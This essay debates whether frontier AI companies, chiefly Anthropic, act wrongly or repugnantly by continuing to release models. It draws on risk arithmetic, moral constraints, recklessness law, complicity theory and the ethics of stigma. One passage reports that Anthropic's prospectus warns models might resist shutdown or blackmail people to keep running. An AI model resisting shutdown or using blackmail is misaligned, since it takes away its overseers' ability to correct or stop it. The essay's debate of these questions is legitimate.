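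Events in 2026 give some evidence of how far one actor can influence others. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought safety concerns into the mainstream, and one employee leaving is a small event compared with a leading company closing. After Amodei called for slower progress, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a halt.

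On this record, giving one company's departure much more than a 5% chance of halting everyone would be optimistic. But leaving might still be better even if it only slowed the others down. In the example where *s* is 2, a one in five chance of cutting the risk from 30% to 20% would make leaving better, because it would lower the expected risk by 2 percentage points.

A leading company is probably less replaceable than a follower, so it has a harder time arguing that others would do the same thing anyway. If the leader stops, the runner-up first has to catch up, whereas the leader may carry on at much the same speed if the runner-up stops. William Saunders (2024), who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, adds in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a close competitor may be unable to overtake the leader if it has kept up largely by copying it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the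 Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

### Bob's murderers

Some critics think none of this arithmetic matters, including Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong and made the proposal about companies asking to be shut down. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against him in the thread. Nanda didn't claim that Anthropic was acting well overall, but he thought a plan like Anthropic's could be right if it made extinction less likely.

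Pace said that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. He applied the same reasoning to building a machine that might kill everyone. Nanda objected that nobody at Anthropic intends to kill anyone, and preferred to compare the work to risky surgery. Pace rejected that comparison because nobody has consented to the risk.

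The story about Bob has another problem. If the other murderers will still try to kill him, one more attempt makes him less safe, however clumsy it is. According to the defence of AI companies, though, a careful company takes the place of a careless one. Another participant invented a case, partly as a joke, in which one attempt does replace the others. Three hitmen are after someone, and a friend hires a fourth who has terrible aim. Whoever arrives first starts shooting, and the others panic and run away. Suppose that each hitman is equally likely to arrive first, that the original three never miss, and that the fourth misses half the time. Hiring him cuts the target's chance of dying from 100% to 87.5%.

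The target would presumably be glad of the fourth hitman if there were no other way to get help. But critics replied that in real life people should call the police. One added that in the AI version, whoever hires the fourth hitman gets a fortune if he misses. That is a reason to distrust the friend's estimate of the odds, though it doesn't change the odds themselves.

For AI, calling the police means asking governments to stop everyone. The American government has so far refused, so a defender can say that the police won't come. But a company can fairly say this only if it has called them. Even then, the friend should look for someone else who can help, and shouldn't give the other hitmen a reason to hurry.

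Nanda also asked whether Pace's rule would require a country to give up its nuclear weapons even if its enemies kept theirs. Pace wasn't sure. He thought that if nuclear winter seriously threatened humanity's survival, unilateral disarmament might be right, and a nuclear power should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm. But the comparison does little to help AI companies. A country can keep nuclear weapons to deter an attack and never fire them, whereas a company that builds AGI doesn't deter its rivals from building it, and it makes money by using the system.

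### Why a rule might forbid the safer option

Pace treats the ban on building such a machine as a constraint, a rule that holds even when breaking it would have better results. Constraints can seem paradoxical, because if killing is so bad, it is odd to forbid someone to kill one person to prevent two killings. In Pace's example, an assassin is about to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other. Pace thinks you should still be prosecuted for murder if you accept.

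Some philosophers explain moral constraints by the victim's claims. On this view, we may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five, because a person isn't a resource for saving others. This explanation doesn't fit an AI race very well. If staying in the race lowers the risk from 30% to 28.25%, it lowers everyone's risk, so the company isn't sacrificing some people to protect others.

Other philosophers appeal to a person's special responsibility for what he does himself. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but needs work. Someone offers him a job developing them. If he refuses, a rival will take the job and do the research with much more enthusiasm. Williams argues that utilitarians are too quick to conclude that George should take the job, because they treat his own projects and commitments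 as just more items to add up.

George's case resembles the defence of Anthropic in one respect, since he could do some good by keeping a more zealous person out of the job. But he would do it by working slowly, whereas Anthropic has become one of the best in the world at building AI models.

Nanda could reply that George's principles don't help the people his rival's weapons kill. Putting one's own integrity first may seem self-indulgent when everyone's life is at stake. But this objection works only if George would actually protect them by taking the job. The appeal to responsibility therefore gives a company a reason to stay out, though many people would think that a large enough reduction in risk could outweigh it.

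### Harm that nobody intends

A rule against killing one person to save two doesn't necessarily forbid risking people's lives to protect them. Moral constraints are usually strictest about intended harm. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, a pilot may sometimes bomb a weapons factory knowing that a few civilians will die, but may not kill those civilians to terrify their government into surrendering. He must not intend the deaths, and the military benefit must be large enough to justify them. Most versions also require him to look for a less harmful way to achieve it.

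An AI company doesn't want to cause extinction, and extinction wouldn't further its aims. So double effect doesn't forbid its work outright, but the other conditions still apply. The company must show that the benefit is large enough, which requires the arithmetic that Pace wanted to avoid. It must also show that lobbying, research on weaker models or a slower pace wouldn't do as well.

One of Pace's allies in the thread said that constraints concern what people do, not why they do it. The law punishes some unintended harm. If a man kills a pedestrian while racing friends through a town, he can go to prison, and it's no defence that a worse driver would otherwise have taken his place. A constraint can therefore cover recklessness. But a jury might be more sympathetic if he had joined the race to get in front of the others and slow them down, and had actually slowed down.

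### Whether people can be trusted with exceptions

Pace agrees that results ultimately matter. He thinks people should follow rules against lying, stealing and building doomsday machines because people are bad at predicting what will happen if they break them. His example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after misusing customers' money. Bankman-Fried might regret particular deals with a competitor or the government, but Pace would say he should never have taken the deposits.

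Nanda doubted that ordinary rules work as well in a situation this unusual. Someone who isn't murdered normally stays alive, but if one company doesn't build AGI, another may build it anyway. The rule against murder also helps everyone because nearly everyone accepts it, whereas the other AI companies would keep working if Anthropic stopped. Pace answered that people have found good rules for situations earlier generations never faced, such as the rule against publishing strangers' private details on web forums. He added that people can follow a rule before everyone agrees to it, and he thinks some of them must.

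Whether the rule against building would have better results depends on how often companies misjudge the exceptions and how much damage they do when they are wrong. Suppose a company has concluded that staying lowers the risk. If it is right, *s* is 2 points and staying lowers the risk by 1.75 points. If it is wrong, *s* is 5 points and staying raises the risk by 1.25 points. The company's judgement then beats the rule if it is right more than about 42% of the time. But if *s* is 10 points when the company is wrong, staying raises the risk by 6.25 points, and the company needs to be right more than about 78% of the time. Pace's argument is therefore strong only if overconfident companies greatly speed up the race.

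The chance that someone wrongly goes ahead also grows with the number of groups making the decision. Suppose founding another AI company would increase the risk, and ten groups consider it independently. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding it would help, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will go ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It means the people who start AI companies are likely to be the ones who overestimated the benefits, even if most who considered it judged correctly.

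This supports a strict rule against starting a new frontier company. It gives less support to a rule that every existing company must leave, because leaving can also be an irreversible mistake. Nanda had already said that a company must allow for its own biases before relying on his exception, but a company with a large financial stake may not notice how biased it is.

### If every company reasons this way

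OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI all began partly because their founders worried about who else would build AGI first. If each thinks it would be twice as safe as either of the others, at least two of them are wrong. Each would still have the same argument for staying in the race, and could point to the other two as evidence that the race would continue without it.

Defenders of the British slave trade made a similar argument, saying that if Britain abolished the trade, other nations would take it over. In 1792 the prime minister, William Pitt, asked how the trade could ever end if every nation waited for the others to agree. He pointed out that foreigners could use Britain's refusal to stop as an excuse for their own. Britain abolished its trade in 1807 and then pressed other countries to do the same. The defenders' prediction was partly right, since roughly a quarter of all the enslaved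 people shipped across the Atlantic made the journey after that year.

Even so, each abandoned voyage that nobody replaced spared the people it would have carried. A company that refuses to build AGI may not spare anyone, because a single other company could build a system that kills everybody. Its refusal helps if it delays that system, changes how someone builds it or persuades others to stop. Pitt's answer is therefore less decisive for AI, but an agreement between the companies is more valuable, because one company that continues can undo the good the others do by stopping.

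The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined 100 villagers who each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all the bowls end up empty. Glover argues that each bandit should count his share of the total harm, which is one lunch, the same as the week before.

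This is a good reply to companies that say their own contribution to a shared danger is too small to matter. The excuse that someone else will do it is different, because if a reformed bandit stays at home and another man steals in his place, the villagers still go hungry. Glover discusses a principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a person should refuse to take part in a lie even if he can't stop it from ruling the world. Someone who accepts this principle can condemn the replacement bandit and any AI company that joins a race to disaster. Someone who cares only about results will ask what refusing might change, such as whether other bandits would start to feel ashamed.

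Derek Parfit offers another answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference to whether he died, but together they killed him. Parfit thinks each acted wrongly because of what they did together. By this reasoning, an AI company can't excuse itself by showing that it is replaceable. But this doesn't refute the defence of a company that really does make the others safer. If one gunman had fired to knock the other's rifle aside, we wouldn't blame him just for firing.

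### Saunders's demand for evidence

Even if the benefits of a company staying in the field outweigh the costs, the company may not know enough to rely on that. Saunders thinks people shouldn't impose serious risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He says a company should examine the benefits as rigorously as the costs, have independent people check the case, and leave a large margin for error. Benefits 1.1 times the costs wouldn't be enough, though ten times might be.

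In the example with a *q* of 25%, the careful company's chance of winning lowers the risk by 3.75 points. If *s* is 2 points, the benefit is less than twice the harm. A tenfold margin would require *s* to be below 0.375 points, and nobody could show that about a leading AI company. In a discussion of the essay, one reader thought such a strict margin would stop honest companies from doing almost anything dangerous. Saunders then dropped the tenfold figure and suggested that people should instead be about 95% sure that an act would do more good than harm, after allowing for their own bias.

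There is so little evidence about the relevant numbers that probably no one could be 95% sure. A defender can object that a company would also struggle to be 95% sure that leaving did more good than harm. Saunders says he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, because the failures would be unrecoverable. But extinction caused by a careless rival after a careful company leaves would be just as unrecoverable. So his demand must rest partly on the view that people are more responsible for dangers they create than for those they fail to prevent. Many people share that view, but Nanda rejects it when a terrible outcome is plausible either way.

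The demand is easier to defend as a requirement to collect evidence. Saunders worries about racing against "your own shadow", where a company assumes without checking that a rival is close behind. He would have wanted to do what the physicist Joseph Rotblat did and leave the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany was unlikely to build an atomic bomb. He therefore says that a company in a race should write down in advance what would make it stop, such as a comfortable lead or a change in how dangerous its rivals are, and keep checking whether that has happened.

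An AI developer could leave the race without closing. Saunders thinks it could keep selling products and make models of a fixed ability more reliable, while no longer trying to make them generally smarter. It would keep some revenue and influence, so staying and leaving would differ less than in the simple calculation.

### Following instead of leading

The defence may justify having strong models without justifying the release of state-of-the-art ones. One critic in the thread thought a company could take part responsibly if it released a model right after its top competitor did, made it only as strong as the competitor's, and charged slightly less. The company would also have to support regulation and have a governance structure that could restrain it. He didn't think any existing company met these conditions.

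Such a company would take customers from the leader without showing anyone how to make a better model. It might still speed up the race, because a leader that loses customers has a reason to release something stronger. But it would probably do so less than a company that keeps setting new records. Amodei says the Race to the Top works best for the leading company but still works "to some extent" for others. If so, Anthropic could speed up the field less and lose only some of its influence. Defenders of its record-setting releases need to show that the benefit of the extra influence outweighs the harm of the extra speed.

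However, a follower has to be able to keep up. If it can only learn to build a competitive model by training at the frontier, it may create most of the danger internally before it releases anything. It could also fall so far behind that customers and governments stop paying attention to it.

### Supporting a binding halt

Samin argued that if Anthropic stays in the race only because others would be worse, it should say so and ask the American government to stop everyone, including Anthropic, from building the dangerous system. Someone who joins a race only because it will happen anyway should want the authorities to call it off. If the company opposes a halt that would bind all its rivals, it must have some other reason for building AGI.

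Amodei has other reasons for opposing a pause, such as AI's benefits. They may be good reasons, but unlike the claim that someone else would build it, they require him to defend taking the risk even if everyone could agree to stop. The 30% figure doesn't help him there, because under a general halt he must compare his own company's 15% risk with a risk from AI of zero.

He also now says that companies must slow down, and he has called for legal limits on the industry's pace. The first statement means that Anthropic is in a race by Saunders's test, whatever the company calls it, because Saunders considers a leading AI company to be racing if its people think slower development would be better for the world, all else being equal. The call for legal limits goes some way towards what the defence requires. A company can also have honest doubts about a halt, for instance because it expects other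 countries to cheat or thinks that a badly written law would drive research into secret laboratories.

But those are objections to particular halts, and a company could describe one that it would accept, including how other countries would have to prove that they had stopped, how long the halt should last and what evidence would end it. It could lobby for that halt while continuing to work, so it would lose little if the proposal failed. If everyone agreed to the halt, the company could no longer say that someone else was going to build it.

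## From impermissible to repugnant

If the critics are right on every point so far, a company does wrong by releasing its next model. Whether the release is also repugnant depends on what the decision-makers knew, what they wanted and how carefully they thought.

### Bad acts and bad people

In the late 1950s the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because he thought a baby lying on its back might choke. Millions of parents did so, and the position turned out to raise the risk of cot death. These parents did the wrong thing, but hardly anyone blames them, since they followed the best advice they could get. In 2005 Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a proper review of the evidence available by 1970 might have saved at least 50,000 babies in Europe, America and Australasia. The experts who kept giving the advice after 1970 are harder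 to judge, because they also meant well but could have checked the evidence.

People can also do the right thing for bad reasons. A factory owner might report a competitor for leaking poison into the town's water only because he wants to ruin him. The owner ought to report the leak, but he deserves little admiration for it. Similarly, an AI company might withhold a dangerous model only to keep its hacking abilities for itself.

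The reader who answered Samin kept these judgements separate. He or she called most Anthropic employees "abhorrently reckless" about AI risk, mainly because people in tech are generally irresponsible, but rejected the argument that unsolved risks make shipping repugnant. These two views are consistent. A driver who never checks whether the light is green is reckless, even when it is green and he may cross.

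### What recklessness requires

Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, a person is reckless about a harm if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause it. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in his situation. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent, which is less serious. Recklessly endangering others is an offence under the Code even if nobody gets hurt.

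The companies' leaders are aware of a risk. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models. Speaking for himself, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

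Anthropic's prospectus is further evidence. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to keep running, and that new models might come too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic also said it could give "no assurance" that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks would succeed, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

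After signing such a document, executives can't plausibly claim they were unaware of the danger. But thezvi points out that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company considerably downplays the danger. Executives can also acknowledge what advanced AI systems could do without admitting that Anthropic's next release will make a catastrophe more likely. Similarly, a brewer who knows that drunk drivers kill people may honestly doubt that his new beer will add to the deaths.

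The awareness requirement also reverses the LessWrong reader's guess that most senior leaders and alignment researchers at Anthropic were not reckless. Under the Code, they are the most exposed to the charge, because they have thought hardest about the risk. A junior engineer who vaguely assumes that somebody will sort it out isn't consciously disregarding the risk, and is at most negligent. In everyday speech, though, people often call his attitude worse, because he hasn't bothered to ask whether his work might kill them.

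A risk can be substantial even if the harm is unlikely. In 1997 Nathan Hall, a trained ski racer, was skiing too fast to stay in control at Vail, Colorado, when he hit and killed another skier. Lower courts threw out a charge of reckless manslaughter because his skiing had not been more likely than not to kill someone. The state's Supreme Court reinstated the charge in 2000 and held that a risk of death well below 50% can be substantial. It thought a jury could infer from Hall's training that he knew the danger. The jury convicted him only of negligent homicide, which doesn't require knowing the danger.

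By that standard, a 1% chance of killing everyone is clearly substantial. But the Code concerns the risk that results from a person's own conduct, which for a release is the added risk, *p* − *q*. That could be substantial too, but a company that believes it is lowering the risk will deny that there is any added risk to disregard.

Companies can also say that they don't disregard the risk, because they work hard to reduce it. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, in which the company told investors that its call to pace the frontier did not describe its own timelines. In any case, a driver who knows his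 brakes are failing is reckless even if he sounds his horn at every crossing, and a company's precautions are likewise a good defence only if the remaining risk is worth taking.

Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable. A surgeon who knows that half his patients die on the table may still not be reckless, because without the operation they would all die. Whether a release is justifiable depends on its benefits, on consent and on what rivals would do. So critics can't prove that a release is wrong by calling it reckless. They first have to show that the risk is unjustifiable. If it is, the companies' awareness of the risk makes the wrong worse.

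Four campaign groups took a different legal route in November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, claiming that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover July's attack on Hugging Face. If so, nobody at OpenAI was consciously disregarding the attack while it went on. A charge of recklessness would have to claim that OpenAI ran the test knowing that its monitors might miss such an attack. The groups are seeking an injunction under a California law on unfair business practices, so they could win without a court deciding whether any executive was reckless.

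### Believing that you are lowering the risk

One Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong about working to make the company's models more capable. The employee thought that this reduced existential risk overall, but put the chance that it was "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful" at around 25%. Although the employee knew the risk was serious, a sincere belief that the work reduced risk overall would mean that doing it didn't show the contempt for other people's lives that would make it revolting. It would be very different if the employee expected the work to make extinction more likely and did it for the salary.

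But sincerity isn't a complete excuse. The Model Penal Code allows some otherwise criminal acts if the person believes they are necessary to avoid an evil that is in fact greater. A hiker caught in a blizzard, for example, may break into a cabin. But someone who was reckless in judging that the act was necessary, or in getting into the situation, can't use this defence against a charge that requires only recklessness. Both exceptions could matter for an AI company. Its leaders may never have let a sceptical outsider check their belief that they make the race safer, and they may have helped start the race that they now say leaves them no choice.

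So blame depends a good deal on how someone came to hold the belief. The parents who followed Spock had no practical way to check his advice. AI executives are more like the experts, because they can commission independent reviews and say in advance what would change their minds. If they do this honestly and are still wrong, they may deserve criticism but hardly revulsion.

Self-interest is a reason to want such checks. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they first traded at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so an employee with $10 million in shares could have sold $1 million worth that day.

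A financial stake makes someone's belief weaker evidence, though it doesn't make the belief false or insincere. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's presence lowers the risk. Suppose also that a disinterested expert would say it does in 80% of cases where it really does, and in 20% of cases where it doesn't. If she says it does, your estimate should rise to 80%. Now suppose a shareholder would say so in 95% of cases where it does and 70% where it doesn't. His agreement should raise your estimate only to about 58%.

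Money may not be the main bias. Anthropic gives its employees special votes largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so some have presumably pledged a good deal. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writes that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy", and that such surroundings would distort anyone's view of technical progress, though he doesn't blame most of them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* identifies a paradox at the centre of the company's vision, that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer. People who believe this can take almost any bad news as a reason to keep building, since each new failure shows them that they need a stronger model to study.

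Lambert thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. If he is right, releasing models may be permissible even though some of the people doing it believe they are risking everyone's lives. A man who fires into a crowd, wrongly believing his gun is loaded, hurts nobody but shows something terrible about himself. That comparison fits an employee who thinks the work raises the risk and does it anyway, but not one who thinks the work protects people.

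### Coxon and George

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026. Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that his posts about the resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", a common suspicion when people in the industry say that AI could end the world. Lambert also thinks he was sincere. Coxon had arranged a newspaper story beforehand, but Lambert believes that nobody, including Coxon, foresaw how far the warning would spread.

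A useful comparison is Bernard Williams's chemist George, who could take a weapons job to keep a keener rival out of it. Williams gives George strong reasons to accept. His poor health limits the work he can do, he has small children, and his wife's job supports the family but puts them all under strain. She sees nothing especially wrong with the research. Williams still thinks George would be right to refuse, because opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments around which George has built his life. Williams thinks that asking him to set it aside because of what a rival happens to want attacks his integrity, meaning his ability to act from such commitments.

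Unlike George, Coxon had already done the work. What he contributed in three years remains, and if a less worried researcher has replaced him, Anthropic may now be slightly less careful. On Williams's view, this doesn't mean he should have stayed. But Coxon can also defend his decision to leave by its results. He made extinction a subject of ordinary conversation, while George's quiet refusal would have changed almost nothing.

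Integrity can also be a reason to stay at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith had worked on the dangers of AI for years before he took a job shaping Claude's character, and the job continues that commitment. He is more like a chemist who joins a weapons laboratory to prevent leaks than one who makes weapons slowly. But good safety officers help a laboratory keep running, and Carlsmith has serious doubts about Anthropic's central project.

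Williams's account is of limited use to outsiders deciding whom to condemn. Coxon and Carlsmith may both be acting with integrity, and so might an enthusiast who has dreamed since childhood of building superintelligence. Anyone who wants to know how much blame these people share for their employers' actions needs an account of complicity.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a humanitarian doctor, and the philosopher Robert Goodin provide one in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). To be complicit is to contribute knowingly to somebody else's wrongdoing. They suggest that the blame depends roughly on

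(responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that the help would contribute to the main act, and knew that the main act was wrong. Badness is how wrong the main act is. Contribution depends on things such as how central the help was and whether anyone can reverse it. Shared purpose is how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants.

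Because the first three factors are multiplied, that part of the blame disappears if any of them is zero. Nobody is complicit in a wrong by helping with a release that isn't wrong. If the release is wrong, most AI researchers bear a lot of responsibility, since they could easily find other work and many know the arguments. A researcher who improves training contributes far more than a cook in the company canteen. Saying that someone else would have done the job doesn't help much, because for Lepora and Goodin it is enough that the contribution could have been essential.

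Alignment researchers are harder to classify because their work may make the model less dangerous but may also make it easier to sell. One said on LessWrong that taking the risk from AI very seriously was "precisely why" he worked on alignment at OpenAI. His purpose is quite different from winning the race, so he scores low on shared purpose. He can still contribute to the race if his methods allow OpenAI to release its next model.

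Lepora and Goodin don't think people must always avoid complicity. After the 1994 Rwandan genocide, some of the killers controlled refugee camps across the border and took some of the agencies' aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left rather than help them. Other agencies stayed because the camps were also full of hungry and sick people who had killed nobody. The agencies that stayed helped murderers, but they may have been right to stay, and someone who thinks so can admire both decisions.

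Evan Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said, and both remained at Anthropic. People who stay can press for change from inside. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter calling for tools that would allow a deliberate slowdown in automated AI development. A worried employee can fairly say that such a letter counts for more when the signatories still work at those companies.

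But staying for such reasons is defensible only if something could make the person leave. Another Anthropic employee described keeping a private list of things that would lead to resignation, and had resolved not to treat pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay. This is a good practice, but one item on the list, a severe or wilful violation of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, has a loophole. Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause in February 2026, so failing to pause would no longer violate it. The list would work better if it named specific actions by the company, such as training a model it can't contain, whether or not the policy allows them.

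### The case for stigma

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants people to go much further and treat those who build advanced AI as evil. In another LessWrong discussion, he argued that critics who talk only about technical risks seem not to believe their own warnings. A parent who thinks somebody is threatening his children, he said, denounces that person and rallies others against the threat. Miller would shame and ostracise AI developers, then let them redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their employers.

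He compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. Tobacco kills about eight million people a year, and he argues that superintelligence could kill eight billion. He thinks AI workers seem more respectable than tobacco workers only because society hasn't yet stigmatised them.

This comparison weighs deaths that happen every year against deaths that might never happen. If the AI industry adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, that is 80 million expected deaths, equal to ten years of tobacco deaths. If it adds a hundredth of a point, that is 800,000 expected deaths, equal to about five weeks of tobacco deaths. If a particular company lowers the risk, the comparison doesn't apply to that company.

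The Anthropic employee with the 25% estimate replied that working for a tobacco company takes a worse character, even if AI does more damage, because most AI staff don't believe they are causing such harm. Miller called this special pleading, since AI staff have heard the warnings and their own chief executives acknowledge them. He has a point that AI staff can't easily plead ignorance, but tobacco companies also lied about the harm. In 2006 an American judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the main cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about what smoking does. Anthropic could be blunter, and one commenter complained that few outsiders would know what Amodei meant by things going "really, really badly". But it has put its warnings in a public filing, so its employees aren't taking part in a cover-up.

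Others in the discussion were willing to call the work evil, but not the people doing it. One told a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray that their sins end instead. Calling someone evil makes it harder for that person to change sides gradually, and an accuser who turns out to be wrong can't easily take it back. Miller answered that people had tried friendly persuasion for a decade while the money and the danger grew. He thought critics should polarise the issue while they still have some influence.

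Stigma may not have the effect he wants. After one participant brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, the alignment researcher at OpenAI said that such comparisons made him less willing to engage. Stigma also works best on people who already have doubts. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about the risk, and a campaign drives out 100 of them but only 20 of the others. The company would be smaller, but the worried share of its staff would fall from 30% to about 23%.

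Defenders of stigma can reply that losing 120 people would slow the company, and that talented graduates would hesitate to replace them. Smoking did become much rarer in America as it became less respectable, but taxes and bans also helped, and nobody can say how much of the decline came from shame. The tobacco companies stayed in business with employees who could tolerate the disapproval.

A boycott is a more targeted way to express disapproval, because it puts pressure on the companies without requiring anyone to decide whether a particular engineer is wicked. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and Newport thinks it would be a good start. A boycott also suits people who object specifically to release, because they would be refusing to buy the products they think no company should release.

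### Whether revulsion is evidence

Some people feel that releasing these models is repugnant and see little need for further argument. The best-known defence of trusting such feelings is *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), in which the bioethicist Leon Kass argued against cloning people, soon after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. He granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he thought that in crucial cases revulsion is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". For example, he thought incest between consenting adults was horrible even though hardly anyone can give a fully adequate argument for why.

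The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagrees in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argues that disgust is mostly about contamination and reminders that we are animals, and that people have regularly turned it against groups they wanted to keep down, including Jews, women and gay men. She trusts indignation more because it is a response to harm or injustice, and people can ask whether the harm is real and who caused it.

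In the early 1970s Kass also opposed in vitro fertilisation, which has since produced millions of children whom few people find repugnant. Revulsion is still some evidence. If people recoil from 80% of new practices that are wrong and 40% of those that are fine, revulsion should raise the probability that a practice is wrong from 50% to about 67%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to condemn anyone.

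A further problem with AI is that people's revulsion depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is, so it can't also be evidence for that likelihood. They recoil when they hear that a chatbot's makers think their work might kill everyone, and few recoil just from seeing it explain a tax form. Someone who hears a rumour that his neighbour poisoned her husband may be horrified, but his horror doesn't make the rumour more likely to be true.

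Revulsion is more useful on purely moral questions. Almost everyone is appalled by the man who plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour, and philosophers reasonably treat this reaction as a reason to reject theories that would excuse him. It gives some support to the premise that people may not gamble with others' lives without their consent. But we can't learn from a feeling, however strong, whether a particular release adds to the danger.

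A lack of revulsion isn't good evidence that a release is fine, either. Respectable people in eighteenth-century Bristol invested in slave voyages without much apparent distress. If Lambert is right about the atmosphere inside the AI companies, their staff may have talked about extinction for so long that it no longer shocks them.
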